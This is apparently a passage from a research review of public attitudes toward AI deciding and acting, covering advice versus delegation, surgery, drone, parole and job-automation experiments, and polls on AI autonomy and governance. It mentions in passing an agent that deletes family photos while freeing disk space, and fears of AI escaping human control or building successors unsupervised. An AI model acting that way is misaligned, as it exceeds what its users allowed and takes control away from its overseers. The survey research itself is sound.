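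Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation of AI when separate groups judged AI and a human than when the same people compared the two, but Li and colleagues found no such effect. Both found that people were less favourable to AI when researchers measured behaviour instead of attitudes. Li and colleagues put this gap at 0.27 standard deviations after adjusting for other differences between the studies, but found no clear gap without those adjustments.

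Polls measure attitudes, so they could make people look more willing to use AI than they are. But polls also offer no reward for accuracy, so respondents have no reason to care whether an imagined AI adviser is right. This may make people look less willing than they are. Acceptance was 0.36 standard deviations higher in studies that gave participants an extra incentive to do well.

The 2025 evidence also includes a little on general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT. Li and colleagues counted 37 results on it and found that people accepted it more readily than specialised AI, by 0.28 standard deviations after controlling for other factors. Without those controls, the difference was 0.06 and statistically undetectable, so this is weak evidence that language models have changed people's minds. Human-like looks or language were associated with lower acceptance, by 0.38 standard deviations.

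Privacy was relevant to acceptance, which was 0.23 standard deviations lower for tasks that involved sensitive personal data. It might seem irrelevant from Wheeler and colleagues' model, but that model held trust constant.

### From advice to delegation

A person who receives advice still decides the result. If she first estimates 100, an algorithm suggests 140, and she gives the advice a weight of 0.45, her final estimate is 118. If a fault makes the algorithm suggest 1,400, she will presumably notice and stay at 100. Someone who delegates the estimate gets 140 in the first case and 1,400 in the second, and may not see either number until it has taken effect. Delegating is equivalent to giving all advice a weight of 1 without reading it. In the four comparisons that Logg and colleagues made with identical advice, people gave it an average weight of at most 0.5.

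Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that people care whether an AI advises or acts. They sorted results by whether the AI gave advice that nobody had to follow (134 results) or carried out actions with little or no human intervention (153). Acceptance was 0.335 standard deviations lower when the AI acted (95% confidence interval roughly 0.21 to 0.46), which is more than twice the average reluctance towards AI.

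Every result in the collection compares AI with a human. If people disliked handing over tasks in general, they should also have been less favourable towards humans who act for them, and the effect would largely cancel out in the comparison. The drop therefore seems specific to machines. The researchers suggest that an AI that acts threatens people's sense of control and competence, while one that advises seems to add to their abilities.

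The exact size of this difference is uncertain. The studies were not randomly assigned to use an adviser or an agent, so those with AI that acts may differ in other ways. The estimate is only −0.17 with no adjustments and doubles when the model includes every other study feature. It stays negative and statistically significant throughout, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

Acceptance also rose by 0.02 standard deviations per year of publication. At that rate, AI that acts would take about 17 years (0.335 ÷ 0.02) to become as acceptable as AI that advises is now. This calculation only compares the two numbers, since acceptance may change much faster as agents spread. Wheeler and colleagues note that much of the earlier research predates agents that can complete a whole activity.

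Li and colleagues found that involving users during the task had no detectable effect on the gap (0.05, p = 0.60). This can be consistent with the finding that even a small say over forecasts makes people accept them, because "involvement" here included supplying data and answering the system's questions, which can be a chore and need not give the user any power over the outcome. An agent that asks its user for 20 pieces of information but gives them no say in what it does next would count as highly involving.

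The 2016 laboratory experiment comes closest to measuring advice and delegation with the same algorithm. Besides the groups that had to accept or reject the model, one group saw each of its forecasts and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Their answers ended up 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who made forecasts without seeing the model's. Seeing the advice thus closed about

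1 − 8.18 ÷ 18.66 ≈ 0.56

of the distance. This isn't a true weight of advice, because participants saw the model's forecast before forming their own and may have anchored on it. Even so, people offered the model as advice moved more than halfway towards it, while only 32% of those who had to take or leave its forecasts handed the job over. The model, the students and the potential bonus were the same for both groups.

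The follow-up with 818 people offered all the options at once. After a round of forecasts, 51% to 74% of participants, depending on the group, chose to combine the model with their own judgement, 10% to 32% let the model decide alone, and 11% to 19% relied only on themselves. The typical participant was therefore willing to use the algorithm but not to leave it in charge. A researcher who measured only whether people took the algorithm's advice could easily have mistaken their appreciation of it for support for letting it decide alone.

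Some people do hand over the decision. In Logg and colleagues' airline task, two-thirds of participants let the algorithm's estimate replace their own. But they handed over only one guess about air travel, with at most a dollar at stake, and they knew exactly what the algorithm would do. An agent with access to a bank account could do many more things that its user doesn't expect.

Experiments with language-model agents are starting to test situations closer to real delegation. In a study by Wheeler and colleagues, 248 people used an agent as a daily assistant for tasks such as booking flights and making online payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected how much people trusted the agent and how well their trust matched its performance. This study is a better guide to delegation than a forecasting game, although trusting an agent during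 a study differs from letting it spend one's own savings. A stronger test would randomly assign the same agent either to recommend a purchase or to make it, and participants could lose real money in both cases.

In practice, taking advice can also turn into delegation. Explanations sometimes make people rely more on an AI's recommendations, including wrong ones, without making their joint decisions more accurate. Knowledge workers with more confidence in AI report putting less effort into critical thinking. Someone who accepts every suggestion without reading it has in effect delegated the decision, and their very high weight of advice might reflect tiredness as much as trust.

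An agent's mistakes may also be harder to spot than an adviser's. In experiments where agents negotiate with each other, people represented by a weaker model can get systematically worse deals. A buyer sees the price her agent agreed to, but not the lower price a better agent would have obtained. The loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues observed depended on people seeing both the prediction and the right answer, and many users of agents will never see the right answer. They could remain satisfied for years, and their satisfaction would be counted as acceptance in a survey.

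Almost all of this evidence concerns people who use an algorithm, not people whose lives it affects. In the 2015 experiment, nobody asked the business-school applicants whether they would prefer a model or a stranger to predict their success. MIT Sloan suggests that a recruiter may see sorting CVs as an impersonal job that AI does better, while applicants consider their applications highly personal and dislike the same software. A recruiter who values the software's good advice has a reason to use it, but that doesn't mean the applicants agree to its use.

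## Whether people object to AI's performance or to AI deciding at all

A job applicant may object to screening software because she thinks it picks the wrong people, or because she thinks software shouldn't be picking people at all. To find out which, we could tell her that the software does this better than a human recruiter and ask again. If she drops her objection, it was probably about performance, and the familiarity view predicts that many real objections will fade in the same way as AI improves. If she keeps it, that suggests a fixed limit. Researchers have tried this with hundreds of occupations, a risky operation and a drone strike. Many people changed their minds and a sizeable minority did not, but both responses are harder to interpret than they seem.

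### Better and cheaper AI at work

Friis and Riley ran the broadest version of the test. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, their 2,357 respondents each rated some of 940 occupations twice, first assuming current AI and then assuming AI that does the job better than humans and costs less. Majorities supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the better, cheaper AI. In their working paper's abstract, reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), Friis and Riley describe 12% of occupations as categorically off-limits because people find automating them morally repugnant.

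Friis and Riley conclude that for most occupations, people resist AI because of concerns about its performance. But 58% of occupations having majority support leaves 42% without it, more than three times the share they call off-limits. For the other 30% or so, there was no majority support even for better and cheaper AI, though people didn't find its use repugnant enough to rule out. Some respondents may have been thinking of the workers. Cheaper AI would put more of them out of a job, so describing AI as cheaper could strengthen this objection, which has little to do with AI's skill or whether the job needs a human.

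The survey is more reliable for the labour market as a whole than for any one job. Its 23,570 ratings average about 25 per occupation, so the usual margin of error around an even split is almost 20 percentage points. The second description changed both quality and price, so either could explain why some people switched.

On Friis and Riley's 1-to-7 scale of moral repugnance toward AI doing a job, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and file clerks 2.17. Athletes scored 5.52, which makes sense because people value sport as a human contest, even though machines can already outrun any sprinter. The score of 5.62 for administrative law judges and hearing officers, almost the same as for marriage and family therapists, is more surprising, because getting the right answer is a large part of deciding matters such as disputed disability benefits.

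### When the machine's decision turns out well

In most of the experiments in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), about 240 people from the United States and Canada read about either a human or a machine making a serious decision. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that person or machine to make the decision. Only some of the stories revealed the outcome.

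| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving, outcome unknown | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole, outcome unknown | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| The same surgery, but the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

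A good outcome made both the doctor and the machine more acceptable as decision-makers, but most of the gap between them remained. People rated a machine whose decision saved a child from paralysis slightly below a doctor whose decision killed the child, although the two ratings come from separate experiments with slightly different descriptions.

These results don't establish that people object on principle, because one good outcome is weak evidence of how well a machine usually decides. The operation had a 5% chance of killing the child, so even a careless decision to go ahead would usually have ended well. Participants read in the parole story that the prisoner's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony mattered, so they could also easily have rejected a supercomputer because they expected it to be bad at judging remorse.

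Bigman and Gray therefore also asked 201 people whether a doctor or a computer system should decide about the surgery, and told them the success rate of each. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% chose the computer and 28% chose the doctor, whose decisions went wrong five times as often.

The effect disappeared when people judged only one decider. In another experiment, 409 people read about either the doctor or the computer, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%, and learned that doctors average 75%. They found the computer less acceptable overall, and its success rate made no detectable difference. Bigman and Gray take this as a sign of how stubborn the aversion is. However, the success rate made no detectable difference to the doctor's rating either, so people seem to have been rating who made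 the decision rather than how well it would be made. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether people would accept a computer that performs well.

The 72% also depends on having only two options. When Bigman and Gray offered 100 people a third option, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer alone. This experiment didn't give success rates, but Quinnipiac specified a more accurate AI in its question about scans, and still only 3% wanted to rely on it alone. So people who prefer a superior machine to an inferior doctor may not want the machine to decide by itself. They may expect a doctor and a machine together to make fewer mistakes than either alone, which would be a concern about performance. Neither study told respondents that involving a doctor could make the results worse, so we don't know whether they would still want one involved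 in that case.

### Autonomous drones

Weapons should be a hard case for the familiarity view, since 57% of YouGov's respondents definitely wouldn't let AI choose targets and fire. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested how firm this opposition is by surveying 999 Americans in June 2022. Participants read about a United Nations-backed force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force's commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a nearby village and could use a drone with a remote human pilot or one that chose its own target. The researchers gave different groups different information about how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents.

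With no information about mistakes, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. The other results are odds ratios. The odds of an answer are the share who gave it divided by the share who didn't, so 7% is 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.075. An odds ratio is the number that turns one group's odds into another's. If the ratios apply directly to the 7%, they imply approximately these shares:

| What participants read about mistakes | Odds ratio compared with the row above | Implied share preferring the autonomous drone |
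|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | 2.01 | 13% |
| The piloted drone carries a modestly higher risk | 10.24 | 61% |
| The piloted drone carries a much higher risk | 1.24 (not statistically significant) | 66% |

Nearly nine in ten people who read that the drones were equally accurate wanted the human pilot, though they should have split about evenly if only accuracy mattered. But a modestly lower risk to civilians moved almost half the sample to the autonomous drone. Many people, then, preferred a human only as long as that didn't make civilians more likely to die. About a third stayed with the pilot even when the difference in risk was large, which is close to the 28% who stayed with the worse doctor.

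In a separate survey, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 300 people to estimate the risk without giving them any figures. The average guess was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Much of the opposition therefore probably comes from people expecting mistakes. Even in this survey, people who thought the risks were equal tended to prefer the pilot.

The result doesn't seem to be limited to Americans or to strikes on terrorists. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and that it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

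Rosendorf and colleagues conclude that if autonomous weapons become better than human-operated ones at telling targets from civilians, the public will support them, and a ban may not last. This is plausible, but their evidence doesn't fully support it. Participants had to choose a drone for a strike that was going ahead and were given an undisputed figure from earlier operations. In a real debate, the army and its critics would probably disagree about the figure, and opponents could oppose the strike altogether.

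The drone results also seem to conflict with the reasons opponents of these weapons give. In a 2020 Ipsos poll that Rosendorf and colleagues cite, 66% of opponents said that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line". *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two by separating whether people hold a view as a moral conviction from whether that view concerns the weapon itself or its results. A moral objection can still depend on performance. Someone morally certain that armies must spare civilians would oppose autonomous weapons while they kill more civilians than human pilots do, but could demand them once they kill fewer. In two surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Counting everyone who gives a moral reason as permanently opposed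 would therefore exaggerate support for fixed limits.

### Why the test can mislead

An objection that survives the test may still be about performance, because people don't have to believe what a researcher tells them. Suppose a participant reads that the computer succeeds 95% of the time and the doctor 75%. She believes the doctor's figure but gives the computer's only a probability *c* of being true, and thinks that if it is false, the computer succeeds half the time. She should be indifferent between them when

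95*c* + 50(1 − *c*) = 75, which gives *c* ≈ 0.56.

If she is less than 56% sure of the computer's figure, she should choose the doctor, even if she cares only about the child's chances. Many of the 28% could have reasoned roughly like this. People who already expect an autonomous drone to make more mistakes have a particular reason to doubt a statement that it makes fewer.

Researchers could check this by asking participants, after they have read the scenario, how often they think the machine would really fail. If people who fully believe the machine is better still refuse it, doubt about its accuracy can't be the reason. The survey of 300 people came close to this test, but it measured beliefs without first telling anyone that the machine was better.

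When people stop objecting to an AI after learning that it performs better, the study's design may also explain the change. Bigman and Gray's two options differed only in who decided and how often the decision went well, so participants who wanted to answer sensibly probably used the success rate. Friis and Riley's respondents rated the same job twice and could easily guess how their second answer was expected to change. All the large shifts come from designs like these, where the comparison is hard to miss, and the one experiment that hid the comparison found no shift. Patients seldom see a doctor's failure rate next to a machine's, so better AI may change opinions more slowly outside the laboratory than in it.

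People can also drop an objection for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed when respondents imagined another country working on them. In Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz similarly explains that support rose when his survey presented the weapons as more necessary, and he calls the opposition "contextual". People who hold the familiarity view tend to overlook that an objection can be flexible without being about performance. Someone who accepts a weapon because a rival has it may still think that machines shouldn't decide whom to kill.

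Behaviour is stronger evidence than answers to a hypothetical scenario. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that a one-standard-deviation increase in how strongly people moralised AI predicted a 42% drop in their use of it, even when using it would have benefited them. People held these moral views up to 573 days before the behaviour, so they weren't just inventing principles to justify a habit. Their objections are clearly sincere, but refusing to use a chatbot is a choice about one's own life. It doesn't show how much worse a human judge or surgeon they would accept to keep AI from deciding for everyone.

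### Judges and parole boards

Evidence on government decisions is thinner than on weapons and surgery. Bigman and Gray found one of their largest gaps for parole, but they never told participants that the machine judged prisoners better than the board did. The high repugnance score for administrative law judges suggests that some people would object even if the machine were better. But that score comes from only a couple of dozen ratings and doesn't show how much accuracy people would give up to keep a human judge.

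Chan and Kurtis registered an experiment on AI judges and autonomous weapons that would directly measure whether people object to AI's performance or to AI deciding at all. Participants first choose between humans and AI with equal results. The AI's advantage then grows from 1% to 30%, and anyone who still refuses the AI is offered advantages of up to 100%. Someone who turns down every offer counts as a "never-switcher".

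This improves considerably on a single scenario with "better" AI. Most earlier studies would not distinguish a participant who switches at 5% from one who switches at 75%, although the second values human judgement much more. Participants also go through the sequence separately for public safety, equal treatment of different groups and cost. This matters in court because a system could predict crime well overall and still treat one group unfairly, so a defendant who refuses a more accurate AI judge might accept a fairer one.

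Chan and Kurtis also try to attach a financial cost to participants' answers. They have promised $100 to a campaign group, which is Stop Killer Robots for the weapons scenarios. Participants can raise or lower the donation by giving up 25 or 75 cents of a possible bonus, but only one randomly chosen person's decision takes effect. These stakes are tiny, but better than none. None of the registered outcomes measures whether participants believe the promised improvements, so someone who never switches could still be doubting those improvements rather than holding a fixed limit.

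It is also unclear what "20% better" would mean for a judge. People can see a parole board's mistake when a man it releases commits a robbery, but not when it keeps a man in prison who would never have offended again. A system could therefore make fewer visible errors, and seem much better, by keeping more harmless prisoners locked up. Someone who rejects a "more accurate" parole system because she suspects this is reasonably doubting its performance, even though the researcher has told her that it performs better.

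### Which objections better performance could answer

People in these studies object to more than mistakes. Their reasons differ in whether a more accurate machine would remove them.

| Reason for objecting | Could better performance answer it? |
|---|---|
| The machine will make more mistakes | Yes, if people believe the evidence |
| It has no empathy | Partly, if empathy matters because it improves decisions |
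| Nobody will answer for the harm it does | No, but clear legal responsibility might |
| It is undignified to die or face judgement by algorithm | No |
| People can't make themselves heard | Only if the machine listens and responds |

Empathy came up often. Some of Rosendorf and colleagues' participants preferred the piloted drone because humans have compassion and computers don't. One added that a human could make the moral choice not to fire. That is a prediction about results, so a machine that reliably held fire in the same situations would meet the objection. Another participant thought that killing "needs to be done by human hands", an objection that better accuracy wouldn't address.

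Bigman and Gray found that people rated machines as almost incapable of feeling, and that ratings of the ability to feel and think statistically accounted for much of the gap in acceptability between humans and machines. When they gave the computer an expressive voice and had it describe its own emotions, ratings of its ability to feel rose from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, but acceptability hardly changed (2.29 to 2.43, not statistically significant). The voice may just have been unconvincing or creepy. People also apply this standard to humans. They rated the acceptability of an army officer deciding on a missile strike at 2.76 when the officer was described as having little capacity for feeling, compared with 3.24 for one with a high capacity. So part of the apparent preference for humans is a preference for a decider who understands what is at stake.

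Accountability seems to matter less to the public than to lawyers, at least in the drone experiment. In a further survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief didn't predict which drone they preferred. Telling participants in the main experiment that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths didn't raise support for the autonomous drone either. Perhaps they doubted that the officers would be punished, or cared more about preventing the deaths than about punishing someone afterwards.

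The evidence on dignity is weak, partly because people don't seem to use the word as philosophers do. In the same survey, 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to do it, yet 71% saw no difference in dignity. Participants in the main experiment who were more concerned about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone. However, Rosendorf and colleagues measured this concern partly by asking whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", which is close to asking about the drone again. Many of these participants chose the autonomous drone anyway once the piloted drone became even modestly more likely to hit civilians.

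The objection that AI doesn't give people a hearing is the one that better performance could strengthen. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that a person facing one can't appeal to the attacker's humanity, and a prisoner may feel the same about a parole algorithm. If her file is misleading, a system that corrects its prediction based on her explanation would help her. But if the system can already predict her behaviour accurately from the file, a hearing adds little accuracy, and the prison service has less reason to pay for one.

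## What people think of AI that sets its own goals or governs

The doctor and the computer in Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment had the same aim, to help the child. Pollsters have seldom asked whether people would allow an AI to choose its own aims. They more often ask whether people think AI can act on its own goals, or whether they fear that it will. Neither question measures what people would permit. Someone who thinks chatbots are just autocomplete may not fear them, but still want a law against building anything that picks its own goals.

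### Whether AI can have its own aims

The Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In a supplement to it, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (*Public Opinion on AI Safety*, 2023) asked 1,099 American adults to what extent large language models such as ChatGPT had the capacity for "deciding their own goals". The question was about the models' abilities, not whether they should be free to set their own goals.

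Pauketat and colleagues then used factor analysis, which groups questions by how people's answers vary together. Deciding goals, seeking power and having motivations fell into one group, with loadings (how strongly each question belongs to the group) of 0.74, 0.86 and 0.85. "Maintaining human-safe goals" hardly belonged to that group (−0.12) and instead went with being rational and friendly. So people who thought a model chose its own goals also tended to think it sought power, but these views seem to have been largely unrelated to whether they thought its goals were safe. The respondents were judging the chatbots of 2023, which did much less on their own than today's agents.

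Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025, asking them to respond to related statements (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Generative AI systems… | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| can only do what humans tell them to do | 41.5% | 25.2% | 33.3% |
| are designed to operate with the public's best interest | 28.9% | 29.5% | 41.6% |
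| can make the right decisions without human supervision | 22.3% | 25.0% | 52.8% |
| can distinguish right from wrong | 20.2% | 24.1% | 55.6% |
| should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions | 65.3% | 23.5% | 11.3% |

A third of respondents disagreed that AI can only do what humans tell it to do, but they didn't necessarily think it has its own aims. More than half said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. A chatbot can invent a court case without being told to and without having a goal of its own.

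The statement about the public's interest is also easy to misread, because the summary by Eom and colleagues says "can operate" in the public's best interest, while the questionnaire said "designed to". Someone who thinks that companies design chatbots for profit but that the public benefits anyway could agree with the summary's wording and disagree with the questionnaire's. When Rutgers researchers asked in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Leaving out the people who neither agreed nor disagreed would raise the Wisconsin figure from 28.9% to 41% (28.9 ÷ 70.5), and the different wording and date could account for the rest of the gap.

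Strangely, 65% would hold AI systems responsible for their decisions, though only 20% think such systems can tell right from wrong. Many respondents probably meant that the company should be held liable. If so, we should be careful about taking answers literally when a question treats AI as an independent actor.

### Whether people fear that it will act on them

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports from a September 2026 poll that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. "On their own" could mean that an AI has its own aims, but it could also mean that an AI pursues its user's goal without approval for its actions, as when an agent told to free up disk space deletes the family photos.

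Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking mainly of terrorists or armies. The 33% also doesn't measure how many people fear autonomous agents, because someone who fears both could still have chosen humans.

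Far fewer people bring up the subject themselves. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,184 members of its American panel what they would want to tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Only 20% talked about long-term existential risk, a category that covers both AI escaping human control and people using it as a weapon. Nearly two-thirds talked about everyday uses. The respondents were willing to talk to an AI interviewer, so they may worry less than most people. Still, the gap between this 20% and the 73% who say they're concerned when a pollster asks suggests that, for many of the concerned, the subject isn't one of the first things they think of.

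People also doubt that developers can stay in control. In 2023, the Sentience Institute found that 27% trusted an AI's creators to control it. The question covered "all current and future versions", so someone who trusted OpenAI to control ChatGPT at the time, but not whatever it might build in 2040, couldn't say yes. Respondents could also answer "not sure", so the other 73% were not all distrustful.

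### Whether people would permit it

The AIMS supplement came closest to asking about permission with the statement "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans". A subservient AI presumably wouldn't pursue goals that people object to, although it might choose some goals itself. Pauketat and colleagues found that agreement wasn't clearly related to how risky people thought AI was, or to how much they cared about its treatment. If people wanted AI to serve humans only because they feared it, the most fearful should have agreed most strongly. This supports the fixed-limits view only slightly, because correlations can also be weak when nearly everyone gives similar answers or when people understand "subservient" differently.

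Polls have also asked about stopping or slowing the development of very capable AI. In 2023, 63% of AIMS respondents with an opinion supported banning artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, asked Americans about expert-level and superhuman AI. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. These shares add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both. Someone could consistently do so by wanting a pause first and slow development afterwards.

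But support for stopping looks much smaller when polls also offer slowing down as an option. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred slowing down. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Opinion could have changed in the eleven months after the Future of Life Institute's poll, but the answer options probably explain much of the difference, as they did for loan decisions. People who would prefer a slowdown may well support a pause if the poll doesn't offer slowing down.

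None of these answers amounts to a call for a permanent ban on AI that sets its own goals. People who want a pause "until" AI is safe might accept an AI that chooses its own goals if developers one day meet that condition, or they might still object for a reason the pollster never asked about. Supporters of a ban on smarter-than-human AI could also be thinking of their jobs.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports responses to a more general question in an AP-NORC poll. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States government to ensure that AI stays under human control, which would be hard to reconcile with an AI that chose its own ultimate goals. However, respondents didn't have to weigh human control against anything else, and about as many said the same of protecting the workforce.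 The Quinnipiac University Poll provides better evidence that people would accept a trade-off, since 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

"Human control" can also mean almost anything from approving each payment to being able to switch the system off. Suppose a medical charity runs an AI that decides which diseases to study, and the trustees can overrule it. The AI chooses goals of a sort while the trustees keep control of it. A pollster could find out how many of the eight in ten would object by describing the charity's AI and varying whether the trustees choose the diseases, can veto the AI's choice, or have no say.

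### Better decisions than politicians

In round six of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, 38% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, which might seem hard to reconcile with support for human control. The organisation says this finding has held steady in every round.

People can agree that AI could make better decisions than their representatives without wanting it to make those decisions. Because the question is a comparison, the answer also depends as much on what people think of their representatives as on what they think of AI. For example, a participant who would rate her representatives' decisions 2 out of 10 and an AI's 3 would agree with the statement. A participant who would rate them 8 and 7 would not agree, even though he thinks much more highly of AI than she does.

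The other answers in the same round partly support this reading. Participants trusted family doctors most and AI chatbots second, while elected representatives and civil servants came near the bottom. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people are responding to whatever they find reliable rather than handing moral authority to machines. That seems plausible, though to come second, chatbots must have been trusted more than most of the other institutions on the list, not just politicians. But participants may have been thinking of help with a recipe or a tax form, and trusting a chatbot with those tasks is poor evidence that they would trust one to set taxes.

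The 38% may also be too high for the general public. Global Dialogues recruits through Prolific, and *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared 1,510 Americans from that site with 1,099 recruited from other panels to match the census more closely. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. People from Prolific saw less risk in AI, and 64% of them had talked with an AI, compared with 29% of the others. Support for banning sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences such as suffering, was 57% on Prolific and 66% in the other sample. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI didn't reliably explain the gaps, so weighting probably can't fix them. A steady 38% also doesn't show that individuals have firm opinions. Converse's respondents often switched sides between interviews, and the total barely moves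 when about as many people switch each way.

In the days around 1 November 2025, Rasmussen Reports asked 1,496 likely US voters under 40 whether they would permit three proposals for AI, each conditional on AI continuing to improve (*Toplines*, 2025).

| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI control most public policy decisions | 41% | 49% | 10% |
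| Revise the Constitution so that an advanced AI determines people's rights | 36% | 56% | 9% |
| Let an advanced AI control the world's largest militaries, to reduce deaths in war | 35% | 56% | 9% |

The responses on lawmakers are less clear evidence of consent to AI rule than they appear, because the question began with a statement that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of government officials, agencies and politicians. The question about rights began with a similar statement about dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, the free-market group behind the poll, attributes the result to young voters believing that the current system is failing them (Washington Times, 2025). He may be right, but respondents read or heard about such dissatisfaction just before they answered.

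The proposal about rights is the closest of the three to letting AI set goals, because rights determine what a government may try to achieve. Oddly, support fell by only five or six points when the AI would define people's rights or command the world's armies. Perhaps a third of young voters would accept AI rule in almost any form, but a poll with many careless respondents would produce the same pattern, and opt-in surveys have this problem most with young people. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 34% to 40% strongly opposing each proposal and 15% to 20% strongly supporting it.

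The 41% also fits badly with Pew's survey from June 2025, in which only 27% of adults wanted AI to have any role, big or small, in deciding how to govern the country. Suppose that people under 40 are 37% of adults and that 20% of older adults wanted AI to have some role. The share of younger adults who wanted this would then be

(27 − 0.63 × 20) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 39%.

That is slightly below the share who told Rasmussen they would put AI in charge, and it leaves no room for people who wanted AI only to advise. Likely voters differ from other adults, and the 20% is a guess, but Rasmussen's wording probably raised support.

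An experiment could separate consent to AI government from distrust of politicians by randomly assigning participants to consider replacing politicians with an AI, a panel of independent experts, or citizens chosen by lot. All three should be about equally popular if people are simply fed up with politicians, but the AI should be more popular than the experts if people want AI in particular. The researchers could also omit the reminder about unhappy Americans for half the sample. They could tell some participants that voters could dismiss the AI at the next election, because people who support the AI only on that condition want something fairly close to an ordinary government.

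It would also be worth telling participants who owns the AI. CBS News found in May 2026 that 78% of Americans think AI companies encourage the use of AI to give themselves more power, and 74% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Rasmussen asked only about "an advanced AI system", which respondents might have assumed was neutral. One woman told YouGov's interviewer that she believes in AI but doesn't want the likes of Elon Musk and Sam Altman "determining how my government should act". She might answer very differently if asked about an AI owned by Musk than about one with no stated owner.

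### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will and often should hand authority to such systems. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend, although society would need time to adapt. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

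Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it is extremely common in AI safety circles to expect people to surrender agency, though not everyone there welcomes the prospect.

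Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender free will. He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes AI governing society but thinks it is often desirable for AI to complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would still slow or stop some automation, such as AI developing its own successors without enough human supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

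Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. All these executives sell products to a wary public, and Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before, so their public statements are weak evidence of what they would build.

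Supporters of handing decisions to AI argue that once it prevents disasters or cures diseases better than people can, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once the cars crash less often than human drivers. Many people accept this reasoning about a single task, as most of Bigman and Gray's participants did when the computer had the better success rate. But hardly anyone wants medical AI to work alone when a human could be involved too.

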